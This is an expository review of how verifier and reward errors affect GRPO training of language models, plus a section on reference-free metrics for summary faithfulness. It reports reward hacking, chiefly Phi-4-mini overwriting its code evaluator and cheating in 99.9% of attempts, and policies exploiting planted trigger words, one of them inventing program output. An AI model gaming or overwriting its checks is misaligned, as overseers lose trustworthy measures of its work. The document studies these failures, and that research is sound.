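In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues call a verifier's error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct. A verifier that flips a randomly chosen tenth of its verdicts makes random errors. An error is systematic if it depends on some other property of the task or the output. Accepting the faulty median function was a systematic error. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can trigger it often enough for training to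 reinforce the behavior that triggers it.

### How random errors shrink the signal

Two numbers are enough to describe random errors. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the expected reward of a wrong output is the false-positive rate. The expected reward of a correct output is one minus the false-negative rate. The gap between them is the Youden index:

J = (1 − false-negative rate) − false-positive rate

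If a verifier has a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.3, a wrong output earns an average reward of 0.1 and a correct one earns 0.7. The difference, J, is 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each sample's reward. If four of eight samples are correct, the expected mean is 0.4, which leaves the correct samples 0.3 above it and the wrong ones 0.3 below. With a perfect verifier, both distances would be 0.5. The errors therefore multiply the distances by 0.6, which is J. Swapping the two error rates changes the expected rewards to 0.9 for correct samples and 0.3 for wrong ones, but the distances stay the same.

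A smaller positive J should therefore slow learning without changing its direction. When J is 0, the verifier accepts wrong and correct outputs at the same rate, so training neither improves nor worsens the policy on average. When J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong outputs at a higher rate than correct ones, and training makes the policy worse.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this argument into an equation. Their simplified policy chooses between a correct and a wrong output for a single task, and p is the probability of the wrong one:

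dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For any p between 0 and 1, every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether wrong outputs become rarer or more common. If J is positive, however small, wrong outputs eventually disappear, so random errors that leave J positive change how fast the model learns but not the final result.

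The equation also implies that a policy that never produces a correct output (p = 1) stays where it is, because training has nothing to reinforce. It further implies that random false negatives slow learning most in its last stage. They make p eventually fall in proportion to 1/t rather than 1/t², so cutting p to a tenth of its value takes ten times as many steps instead of about three times as many.

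### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

The signal shrinks by exactly J only if training stops at subtracting the mean. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which the errors change too. In a large group, the gap between the average advantage of a correct output and that of a wrong one is J/σ. The table works this out for two levels of difficulty:

| Share of outputs that are correct | Perfect verifier | False-positive rate 0.1, false-negative rate 0.3 | False-positive rate 0.3, false-negative rate 0.1 |
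|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 5% | 4.59 | 1.78 | 1.28 |

On the easier task, either set of errors leaves 61% of the gap. On the harder one, 39% remains if most errors are false negatives and only 28% if most are false positives. So at the same J, false positives do more damage on hard tasks. (On tasks that the policy nearly always solves, the opposite holds.)

Verifier errors can distort training far more in a single group than they do on average. Suppose all eight programs in a group are wrong and the tests accept one of them. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the accepted program gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. A perfect verifier would have rejected all eight, so the group would have had no effect on training.

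If the tests pass each wrong program at random with a probability of 10%, at least one program in a group of eight wrong ones will pass 57% of the time. But each wrong program is equally likely to pass, so over many groups the resulting training updates tend to cancel out. If the tests always accept the same fault, the updates consistently favor programs with that fault.

### Random errors in code training

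Rad and colleagues tested their prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python while flipping test verdicts at chosen rates. As predicted, held-out scores rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

Not all the noisy runs reached the clean run's score, though. According to Gupta and Joshi, the final score at J = 0.3 was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. The policy went through the training data only twice, whereas the theory describes training that continues indefinitely. The low score even without errors also suggests that most of these tasks were hard for the model, which may be why false positives lowered the score more than false negatives did.

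Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, examined how much it matters where in a group the errors fall. They trained models on 374 MBPP tasks with three tests each, drew 16 samples per group, and paid a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed. During training they inverted test results at a fixed rate in four different ways. They then scored the models with the unaltered tests on 90 held-out tasks. These are the final scores when they inverted 10% of results:

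| What each error inverts | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean tests) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every result in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All of one sample's results | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| A single result | 0.852 | 0.864 |

At the same error rate, errors that affected the whole group together did less harm than errors that affected samples separately. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the exact differences.

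The arithmetic of GRPO explains at least part of this. Inverting every result in a group reverses all the advantages. If that happens one time in ten, the average advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the clean one, so it still points the right way. If every program in a group fails every test, inverting the results gives them all full marks, which produces no update. Errors that affect programs individually can instead give one wrong program a large advantage, as in the example of 2.65.

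Plesner and colleagues tested higher rates only for errors that invert the whole group. For Qwen3 8B, they averaged two late evaluations of each run. The score was 0.890 without added errors and stayed within one point of that at error rates up to 20%. It was 2.0 points lower than the clean score at 30% and 8.4 points lower at 40%. At 50%, where J is zero, the average score was 0.355, below the untrained model's 0.487, and scores varied greatly between runs.

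These results do not establish that a 20% error rate is safe. The 95% interval for the difference at that rate ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it omits the uncertainty from having only 90 held-out tasks. The measured effect also depends on the metric. At a 40% error rate, the best pass@1 fell from 0.814 to 0.756, while pass@16 stayed level with the clean runs.

Plesner and colleagues claim less in the latest version of their paper than early readers took from it. Zhang cites it for a tolerance of up to 15%, and Gupta and Joshi cite it for the advice to put precision first, which means avoiding false positives even if that produces more false negatives. Plesner and colleagues now write that their experiment with unequal error rates cannot support such a preference. In that experiment, one random decision per group determined whether passes became failures, and another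 determined whether failures became passes. If only one of the two changes happened, all the rewards in the group became equal and the policy learned almost nothing from it. Swapping the two error rates therefore barely changed the training signal.

In another experiment, a language model replaced the test runner. It read each program and predicted whether the program would pass each test, and its errors were not random. The policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter verifier peaked at 0.871 and finished at 0.869. The policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter verifier peaked at 0.704 early in training, then fell to 0.652 while the scores the verifier gave it kept rising.

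Both verifiers accepted over 90% of the correct outputs, but a smaller share of the outputs accepted by the 4-billion-parameter verifier were correct. The policy trained with that verifier may have learned to exploit its false positives, but the experiment doesn't settle this, because there was one run per verifier and each verifier scored only the outputs of the policy trained with it. By the selection formula, a worse policy would lower the correct share of accepted outputs even if the verifier's error rates stayed the same.

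### Errors that a policy can learn

Egashira and colleagues studied systematic errors by planting them in a verifier. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, a task for which they could always compute the true reward. With a correct verifier, the success rate rises from about 20% to 90%.

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. One verifier rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark. The policy stopped using the mark and then learned the arithmetic almost as well as usual. Another verifier rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at the task.

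The policy can recover like this only if it sometimes produces an output that the verifier accepts. If a verifier rejects everything in some domain, the policy learns nothing there. In code, a policy can learn the warning text that the pandas test requires because it sometimes writes that text already, but it has little chance of guessing a private function name.

Systematic false positives did lasting harm. One verifier accepted answers that were only close to the right one. The policy became good at approximate arithmetic, and by about step 50 the verifier was accepting nearly every output. The samples in a group then all received the same reward, so learning stopped and there was no training signal to make the answers exact.

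Other verifiers accepted any output that contained a particular word, and their effect on training depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi report final success rates of 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the policy opened its answer with that word and then worked through the sum much as before. With "python", it wrote a program and made up the program's output. One such answer to 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 was −033.054, while the correct answer is 79.637.

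Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect verifier would have given the outputs containing the trigger. In a group with two correct and two wrong outputs, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the trigger appears only in the two wrong outputs, its conditional advantage is −1. If it appears in one correct and one wrong output, the value is 0.

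They then trained OLMo with many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, because rewarding them reinforced a way of answering that usually fails. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first, because the policy learned them along with correct behaviour. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly disappeared and did no harm.

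J at the start of training can be a poor guide to the result. One comparison used two verifiers, one that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer and one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers and therefore started with a higher J, but training with it went worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the policy learned to aim too high or too low. The false-positive rate also changes as the policy learns. Rad and colleagues allow for this by reading their equation as describing the direction of learning at each moment, but the equation can't predict how the rate will change.

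Using a correct verifier on some training steps helped, though less in the worst cases. When training would otherwise have plateaued, using one every ten steps meant that progress was only delayed. When training would otherwise have collapsed, preventing this required a correct verifier every two steps. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

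### Training on weak and strong tests

Planted triggers such as "python" work on every task, but a weak test suite usually rewards particular wrong programs on particular tasks, so the policy may have nothing general to learn from it. Zhang's experiment directly tests how such natural errors affect training.

Zhang trained the same model on the same 250 MBPP tasks under two conditions that differed only in the reward, which came from the original tests in one and the extra tests in MBPP+ in the other. Before collecting the data, Zhang preregistered the main comparison by writing down the question, the method and the size of effect that would matter.

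Zhang trained the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, for 400 steps of GRPO with five random seeds per condition, then repeated the design with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Zhang also used the extra tests to compute held-out scores on 128 other MBPP tasks and 164 HumanEval tasks.

In the main model, the original tests inflated the average training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On held-out tasks, the model trained with the extra tests was only 0.20 points better than the one trained with the original tests. The 90% interval runs from −0.42 to +0.74, well inside the preregistered margin of 1.5 points. Both versions improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks, so the difference is not small because training failed in both cases.

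As described earlier, about half of the main model's rewarded false positives were in fact wrong programs. The shares for the other two models were 45.37% and 62.78%, though the audit behind the 62.78% figure was the least careful. The extra tests also have faults, so the experiment compares a weak suite with a stronger but imperfect one. Training with a perfect suite might give a different result.

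### Predicting where false positives will occur

Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculated what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. This audit predicted where false positives would occur during training. The rank correlation between the audit's share and the false-positive share during training was 0.80 for the main model, and 0.81 and 0.70 for the others, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agree exactly. On the 77 tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

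The audit is less reliable for hard tasks. If only one of 16 programs passes the original tests and that program is correct, the task appears to have no false positives. In each model's results, one such task later had false positives in more than half of its rewarded programs. Still, the errors were concentrated enough that repairing the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half of them.

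The audit works because training did not create these mistakes. Zhang found the same wrong answers in fresh samples from the untrained models as the tests later rewarded. False positives made up 14.5% of the main model's rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise.

Held-out scores hardly changed, even though the rewards did push towards wrong code. In 11.9% of the main model's groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive. In the other groups, false positives and correct programs earned the same advantage, so the reward favoured neither. The mistakes also varied, and on the task that contributed the most mistakes, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. This left the policy little to carry over to new tasks, which probably explains the stable scores.

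### What the small models cannot show

The result covers short exercises, models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 400 training steps. With five seeds per condition, the experiment could not reliably detect a true difference of between about 0.2 and 1.5 points. It also cannot show what a stronger policy would do, since a stronger policy might find faults in the tests that these models never reached.

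Zhang checked whether 400 steps were too few. New runs of 800 steps with the two smaller models showed no growth in false positives. This is fairly good evidence for deepseek-coder but weak evidence for Llama, because the Llama runs would have missed a rise of about four points more often than not. The new runs also used the same 250 tasks, so they do not show what happens with other material.

An average can hide worse performance on some tasks. On the 47 held-out tasks that the audit flagged as weakly tested, the main model did 1.60 points worse after training on the original tests, while deepseek-coder did 1.39 points better. Zhang had not planned this comparison and treats it as exploratory, which seems right given the conflicting results.

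Stronger policies may also make mistakes that are harder to notice. Zhang had large language models read the small models' programs without running them and rate how likely each was to be correct. Given one false positive and one true pass from the same small model, GPT-5.6 would rate the true pass higher about 96% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 89%. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated its own programs, the figure was only 62%, against 50% for chance. Another model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, did about as badly on the same programs. The low figure therefore seems to come more from the programs being hard to judge than from any bias DeepSeek-V4-Pro has towards its own work, but this result covers only two large models on one benchmark.

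### Correcting for known error rates

If the verifier's error rates are known, training can try to compensate for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods, which Gupta and Joshi describe as a backward and a forward correction.

The backward correction needs both error rates. Errors turn an intended reward r into an average of b + J·r, where b is the false-positive rate, so subtracting b from the observed reward and dividing by J recovers r on average. With the rates of 0.1 and 0.3 used above, an accepted output gets (1 − 0.1)/0.6 = 1.5 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.6 = −0.17. A correct output earns 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.

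The method becomes unstable as J approaches zero. If both error rates are 0.45, J is 0.1, and the corrected rewards are 5.5 and −4.5. They still average 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones, but only over many samples.

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, f. This one rate is enough if training gives each accepted output a weight of f and each rejected output a weight of f − 1. With f = 0.3, the weights are 0.3 and −0.7. For a correct output they average 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. For a wrong output, with a false-positive rate of 0.1, they average 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6, which is −J. Training therefore pushes wrong outputs down and leaves correct ones alone. The direction is the same for any positive J.

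A developer can estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected outputs to a second verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that when the planted false negatives depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the two corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

If errors in the reward are random, correcting for them helps little, because the uncorrected reward already moves training in the right direction. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. The backward correction also has to come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it exactly by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

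Both methods assume that the verifier is equally likely to reject any correct output and equally likely to accept any wrong one. A test suite breaks this assumption when it always accepts the faulty median function and always rejects other wrong programs. The backward correction then gives the faulty function the same reward of 1.5 as a correct one. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against an exploitable false positive. In an experiment by Zhu and Kang, the answer key contained the model's own wrong answers, and the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

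### Why the studies seem to disagree

The title of Zhu and Kang's paper, *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, seems to directly contradict Plesner and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi attribute most such conflicts to different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues inverted results at random, whereas Zhu and Kang's answer key rewarded mistakes that the model already tended to make. In Zhu and Kang's study, replacing 10% of the key lowered the average score across five maths benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of it lowered the average by 9.8 points.

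Differences in training method explain some other conflicting results. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time and penalised the policy for moving away from the original model. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that learning under such a penalty stops at a point that depends on J, so longer training need not close the gap. El Mansouri and colleagues also left out GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update. Restoring it in a short run raised the score under noisy rewards by about six points.

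The effect of reward errors also depends on the model. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and flipped the rewards on 40% of them. The model reached 72.0% on one benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that error rate, where J is 0.4.

For code, the most damaging reward errors arise when the policy can change the verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Wu and Tang in which a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. The model first tried to do this and failed, then went back to solving the tasks. Later it succeeded, and by the end it cheated in 99.9% of its attempts at the tasks and solved 1.2% of them. In a similar experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, only two of eight models learned to cheat when they had seen no examples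 of cheating beforehand.

According to the theory, random rewards should teach a model nothing because their J is zero, but they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause. GRPO's limit on each update may have strengthened habits the model already had, or the model may have memorised the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for more than half of the problems. Other model families gained little from random rewards or got worse.

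Gupta and Joshi warn that much of the evidence on how reward errors affect training is fragile. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few policies had more than 32 billion parameters, most tasks were mathematical, and several important results came from a single run or from one policy paired with one verifier. They recommend measuring both of the verifier's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, because rates measured on a fixed set can miss errors that the policy learns to trigger.

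Their search ended in September 2026 and found no training studies of verifiers for coding agents. Comparisons on SWE-Gym and Arctic-SWE have since begun to provide this evidence, showing held-out gains of a few points from fairer or stronger tests. Those gains are larger than the 0.20 points in Zhang's experiment, but the models, tasks and repairs all differ, so it is not yet clear which difference explains the larger gains.

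## How a summary is scored without a reference

A test suite can run the program it checks, but a verifier for summaries has to compare the summary with another text. For a long time, that text was usually a reference summary. The most common comparison is ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words or word sequences two texts share. According to *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026), ROUGE is still the de facto standard for benchmarks.

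A made-up news item shows what the different scores reward. The source has three sentences: "The council approved the bridge repair by 7 votes to 4. Work starts in May. The repair will cost £2 million." Here are three summaries of it:

- **Faithful:** "The council approved a £2 million bridge repair, starting in May."
- **False:** "The council unanimously approved a £2 million bridge repair, starting in May."
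- **Copy:** "The council approved the bridge repair by 7 votes to 4."

### What overlap with a reference misses

Suppose the reference summary is "Councillors voted 7 to 4 to fix the bridge for £2 million." One common version of ROUGE doubles the number of shared words and divides by the total number of words in both texts. The copy scores 0.43, the faithful summary 0.35 and the false one 0.33. The faithful summary gets no credit for "approved" or "repair", because the reference uses "voted" and "fix". The false summary scores slightly lower than the faithful one only because it is one word longer, and an extra word that was true but missing from the reference would have lowered its score just as much.

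Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) warned in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* that ROUGE can penalise a good summary for sharing few words with the reference. BERTScore compares meanings, so it penalises rewording less, but it still doesn't use the source text.

The references can also be poor. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study of XSum, a widely used set of news summaries. That study found that 76.9% of the reference summaries contained at least one word the source didn't support. Much of this is because XSum uses the first sentence of each article as the summary and the rest as the source, so a person's first name, for example, may appear only in the summary. A generated summary that keeps to the source then loses points for leaving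 the name out.

*Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) surveys ways to score generated text without a reference. Most compare the output with its source, predict human ratings or have another language model judge the output. Many still need human ratings or other training data.

### Entailment scores

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To check whether a summary is faithful, the model takes the source as the first text and the summary as the second. Early attempts at this did little better than guessing.

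*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) traced the problem to input length, since entailment models had mostly learned from pairs of single sentences. In one example, a model compared a whole article with a three-sentence summary and gave a 0.91 probability of entailment, although nothing in the article supported the summary's last sentence.

SummaC splits both texts into sentences and runs the entailment model on every pair. If E_ij is the probability that source sentence i implies summary sentence j, a summary with N sentences scores

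(1/N) · Σ_j max_i E_ij

Each summary sentence gets the score from the source sentence that supports it best, and the formula averages these scores. In the article example, the sentence scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scores 0.67.

For the bridge summaries, the pairs might score as follows (the numbers are illustrative):

| Source sentence | Faithful | False | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
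| Approved by 7 votes to 4 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Work starts in May | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Cost of £2 million | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| **Summary's score** | **0.30** | **0.05** | **0.99** |

The method detects the false claim, but it also gives the faithful summary a low score because that summary combines facts from three source sentences, none of which implies all of it. The copy avoids this problem, so a policy trained on this score could learn to copy sentences.

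Laban and colleagues recognised this weakness and tried larger blocks of text. With an entailment model trained on one dataset, comparing each summary sentence with the whole source gave a balanced accuracy of 57.4%, against 70.3% for comparing pairs of sentences. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of faithful and unfaithful summaries classified correctly. With a model trained on two datasets, using the whole source worked slightly better, at 73.1% against 72.1%. Splitting the source therefore seems mainly to have compensated for the limits of the entailment model.

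Taking the maximum also lets one mistaken high score clear an unsupported sentence, and a longer source offers more chances for such a mistake. A second version of SummaC uses all the scores for each summary sentence. It counts how many scores fall into each of 50 ranges and learns from 10,000 examples how to turn the counts into one score. This version was more accurate, but its low scores are harder to trace to a cause.

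### Question-answering scores

Another way to compare two texts is to ask the same questions about both. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced a score called QAGS that works in four steps:

1. A script picks out names and noun phrases in the summary as possible answers.
2. A model writes questions for these answers, and the script keeps the 20 most probable questions after removing duplicates and other poor ones.
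3. A second model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the summary.
4. The script measures the word overlap between each pair of answers and averages the results.

In one example, a summary of a rugby report said that Kevin Sinfield had scored his first try of the season. The question "Who scored their first try of the season?" produced "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the source, which exposed the error.

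QAGS would probably miss the error in the false bridge summary. The error is the adverb "unanimously", and QAGS builds questions only around names and noun phrases, which here are the council, the repair, the cost and May. Questions about those have the same answers in the source and the summary, so all three summaries could score 1. If the false summary had "by a unanimous vote" instead, a question about the vote would probably reveal the mistake.

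Word overlap is also a crude way to compare answers. "11 votes to 4" shares three of its four words with "7 votes to 4", so an answer with the wrong number would still score 0.75. An abbreviation may share no words with the full name it stands for, so a correct answer could score 0.

QAGS doesn't penalise omissions, because all its questions come from the summary. A copy of the whole source would get full marks, as Wang, Cho and Lewis point out. QuestEval, by Scialom and colleagues, therefore adds questions generated from the source and checks whether the summary answers them. Its precision is much the same as the QAGS score. Its recall is

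Σ W(q) · (1 − P(no answer in the summary)) / Σ W(q)

where W(q) is the estimated importance of question q. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low.

Suppose QuestEval generates four questions about the bridge item, with illustrative weights of 0.9 for what the council approved, 0.5 for how it voted, 0.6 for when work starts and 0.8 for the cost. The faithful summary contains the answers to all but the question about the vote, so its recall is 2.3/2.8, or 0.82. The copy contains the answers to only the first two, so its recall is 0.50. If precision is 1 for both, their final scores are 0.90 and 0.67, so adding recall removes the copy's advantage.

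But the false summary may score even higher because of its error. Recall depends on whether the summary contains an answer to a question, not on whether that answer is right. Scialom and colleagues chose this rule so that differently worded answers would still count, and they acknowledge that it can miss false ones. If the model accepts "unanimously" as an answer about the vote, the false summary has a recall of 1 and a final score of 1.

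Question-answering scores are also slow to compute. On the same hardware, Laban and colleagues processed about 23 documents a minute with QuestEval and about 435 with SummaC. QAGS and QuestEval still appear in recent work, such as *QFS-Composer* (2026), on summaries written to answer a user's query. But to check faithfulness, many recent papers use models that check each claim directly.

### Checking each claim against the whole source

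*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced small models that read the whole source together with one sentence of the summary and return a support score. A score above 0.5 usually counts as supported. *PrefixNLI* (2025) turns these verdicts into a score for the summary:

faithfulness = supported sentences / all sentences

MiniCheck works like an entailment score but doesn't split the source, so it can combine facts from several source sentences. If it makes no mistakes, the faithful bridge summary scores 1, the false one 0 and the copy 1. It detects the error without marking down the faithful summary for combining facts, but it can't detect that the copy leaves out the date and the cost.

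The hard part is training a model to do this well. The MiniCheck paper gives the example of a summary sentence stating that some airlines say they can't control the weather or labour problems, and that experts disagree. The sentence makes four claims, because each side takes a position on both problems. In the source, the expert accepts that airlines can't control the weather and disagrees only about labour, so one of the four claims is unsupported. A model that looks only for general similarity could easily miss this.

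MiniCheck therefore used GPT-4 to make training examples that require combining evidence. For the claim that the bridge repair costs £2 million, GPT-4 might write two sentences that support it only together, such as "The repair will cost as much as the new library" and "The new library cost £2 million." A document with both sentences supports the claim, while a version missing either one normally doesn't. MiniCheck also removed sentences from real documents and checked which claims lost their support. It trained its main models on about 14,000 such examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset.

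Other methods first split each sentence into "atomic facts". FActScore, for instance, splits biographies this way and checks the facts against Wikipedia. A biography of 110 to 150 words yields 26 to 41 facts, and comparing each with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. *MiniCheck* found that its models did not need the splitting step. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later used GPT-4.1 to split the claims for ten checkers, and the average scores changed by no more than half a point.

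When a summary is scored by sentence, a sentence such as "It will cost £2 million" may be impossible to judge without the one before it. The score also depends on how the summary is divided into sentences. If the false bridge summary used separate sentences for the vote, the date and the cost, the same error would lower its score to two-thirds instead of zero. Adding more true sentences would raise the score further.

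The score also does not distinguish between kinds of error. In an example from *CHI* (2026), a summary with three wrong names and a summary with three wrong numbers receive the same score, although they need different corrections.

Si and colleagues' model, FaithLens, also explains its verdicts. They trained it partly with GRPO, using human-labelled data and other examples with known answers. It earned one point each for the right verdict, the right format, and an explanation that helped a weaker model reach the right verdict. In their tests, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well on average as GPT-5.2, and 1,200 checks cost $0.10, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2.

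These models are in current use. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) reports scores from MiniCheck and FaithLens, along with AlignScore, a checker trained on 4.7 million examples from several language tasks. It also uses FactCC, an older classifier whose developers made training examples by altering summaries, for instance by negating a sentence. It measures general quality with ROUGE and BERTScore.

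All these checkers measure whether the source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. If a summary adds that the bridge opened in 1910 and the source doesn't mention this, the claim is unfaithful even if it is correct.

### Scores learned from human ratings

A developer can also collect human ratings and train a model to predict them from the source and the output. Ito and colleagues note that this is common in machine translation, where an annual competition produces a steady supply of ratings. Collecting enough good ratings for other tasks is expensive.

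Some developers make artificial ratings instead. They might label a human-written text as good and a damaged version of it as bad, or train a model to predict the scores that a reference-based method would give. The trained model needs no reference when it scores a new output, but it may learn to recognise artificial damage or to reproduce the faults of the reference-based method.

The 2019 study by Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues shows how a small version works. People had rated summaries for readability and for relevance, meaning how well they captured the important parts of the article. The researchers fitted a weighted sum to the geometric mean of the two ratings:

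0.86 · ROUGE-L + 2.27 · answer confidence + 0.64 · answer overlap

ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words, not necessarily adjacent, that the summary shares with the reference, so the combined score still needs a reference. The other two measures use questions generated from the source. The geometric mean makes it hard for a high rating to offset a very low one. For example, ratings of 9 and 1 give 3, whereas their ordinary average is 5.

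Raters in this study did not rate faithfulness separately. The false bridge summary is as readable as the faithful one and covers the same points, so raters might score both the same unless they checked the vote. A model that predicts those ratings perfectly would then miss the error too, and more training data of the same kind would not change that.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model that scores outputs according to written instructions. Developers can change what it measures by editing the instructions, without training a new model.

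In G-Eval, an influential method from 2023, the judge receives a description of one quality, such as relevance, turns it into evaluation steps and then gives a score. Notes by Lex's *G-EVAL* describes how the method avoids coarse whole-number scores by weighting each possible score by the probability the model assigns to it:

score = Σ s · P(s)

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.2 to a score of 3, 0.5 to 4 and 0.3 to 5, the weighted average is 4.1. Taking only the most likely score would give 4 and hide small differences between summaries.

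The scores for the bridge item depend on the judge's instructions. A judge that compares each claim with the source should flag "unanimously". A judge that scores relevance might give the false and faithful summaries the same score, since both mention the approval, cost and date. It would probably give the copy a lower score for leaving out two of these.

Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, criticise methods like G-Eval for giving one score to a whole summary without showing which sentences are wrong. They also consider definitions such as "the selection of important content from the source" too vague to judge consistently. FineSurE instead breaks the judgement into smaller decisions. The judge first labels each sentence as correct or as containing a particular type of error. It then compares the summary with a list of key facts, short statements of what a good summary should include.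 Three formulas turn these decisions into scores:

- Faithfulness = sentences without an error / all sentences
- Completeness = key facts found in the summary / all key facts
- Conciseness = sentences that contain a key fact / all sentences

Suppose the key facts are the approval, the vote, the starting date and the cost. A judge that makes no mistakes would then give these scores:

| Summary | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
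|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| False | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| Copy | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Separate scores show both the false claim and the copy's omissions, which a single average could hide. Conciseness is the weakest of the three scores here because a sentence counts as relevant if it contains one key fact, however much unnecessary detail it includes. A policy could therefore add padding without penalty by writing longer sentences.

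The formulas don't depend on a particular judge. *Progress Ratio Embeddings* (2025) uses FineSurE with Gemma-3-12B, a much smaller model than the GPT-4 version in Song and colleagues' main tests. *Averaging Bias* (2026) uses a judge only for faithfulness. The judge receives the source and one summary sentence and returns 0 or 1. Its instructions include "when in doubt, label the sentence as not faithful", which should reduce false positives but increase false negatives.

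### Why coverage is harder to score than faithfulness

Unlike faithfulness, coverage depends on deciding what the summary should have included. FineSurE states this decision as a list of key facts, and changing the list can reverse the ranking. For a reader who wants to know how divided the council is, the key facts might be only the approval and the vote. The copy would then have a completeness of 100% and the faithful summary 50%.

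Song and colleagues prefer a list written by people, who know what matters in a field such as medicine or sales. Without such a list, FineSurE can derive one from a reference summary, but then the evaluation needs a reference again. It can also have a language model extract the list from the source, in which case the model's output determines what counts as important.

QuestEval weights each question about an article using a model trained on CNN and Daily Mail news summaries to predict whether the human-written summary would answer it. The weights therefore reflect what editors at those outlets tended to include. They may suit a similar news site, but there is little reason to expect them to suit a lawyer reading a contract.

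Gigant and colleagues use word statistics instead. Their score gives high weights to words and phrases that are frequent in the source but rare in other documents, a measure known as tf-idf. Each phrase t gets a weight of tanh(w/r), where w is its tf-idf value and r is its rank in the source, so the top few phrases count most. The score is

(α / N) · Σ W(t)

where the sum covers the phrases in the summary, N is the total weight of all phrases in the source and α is a penalty for length. Without the penalty, a copy of the whole source would get the highest score.

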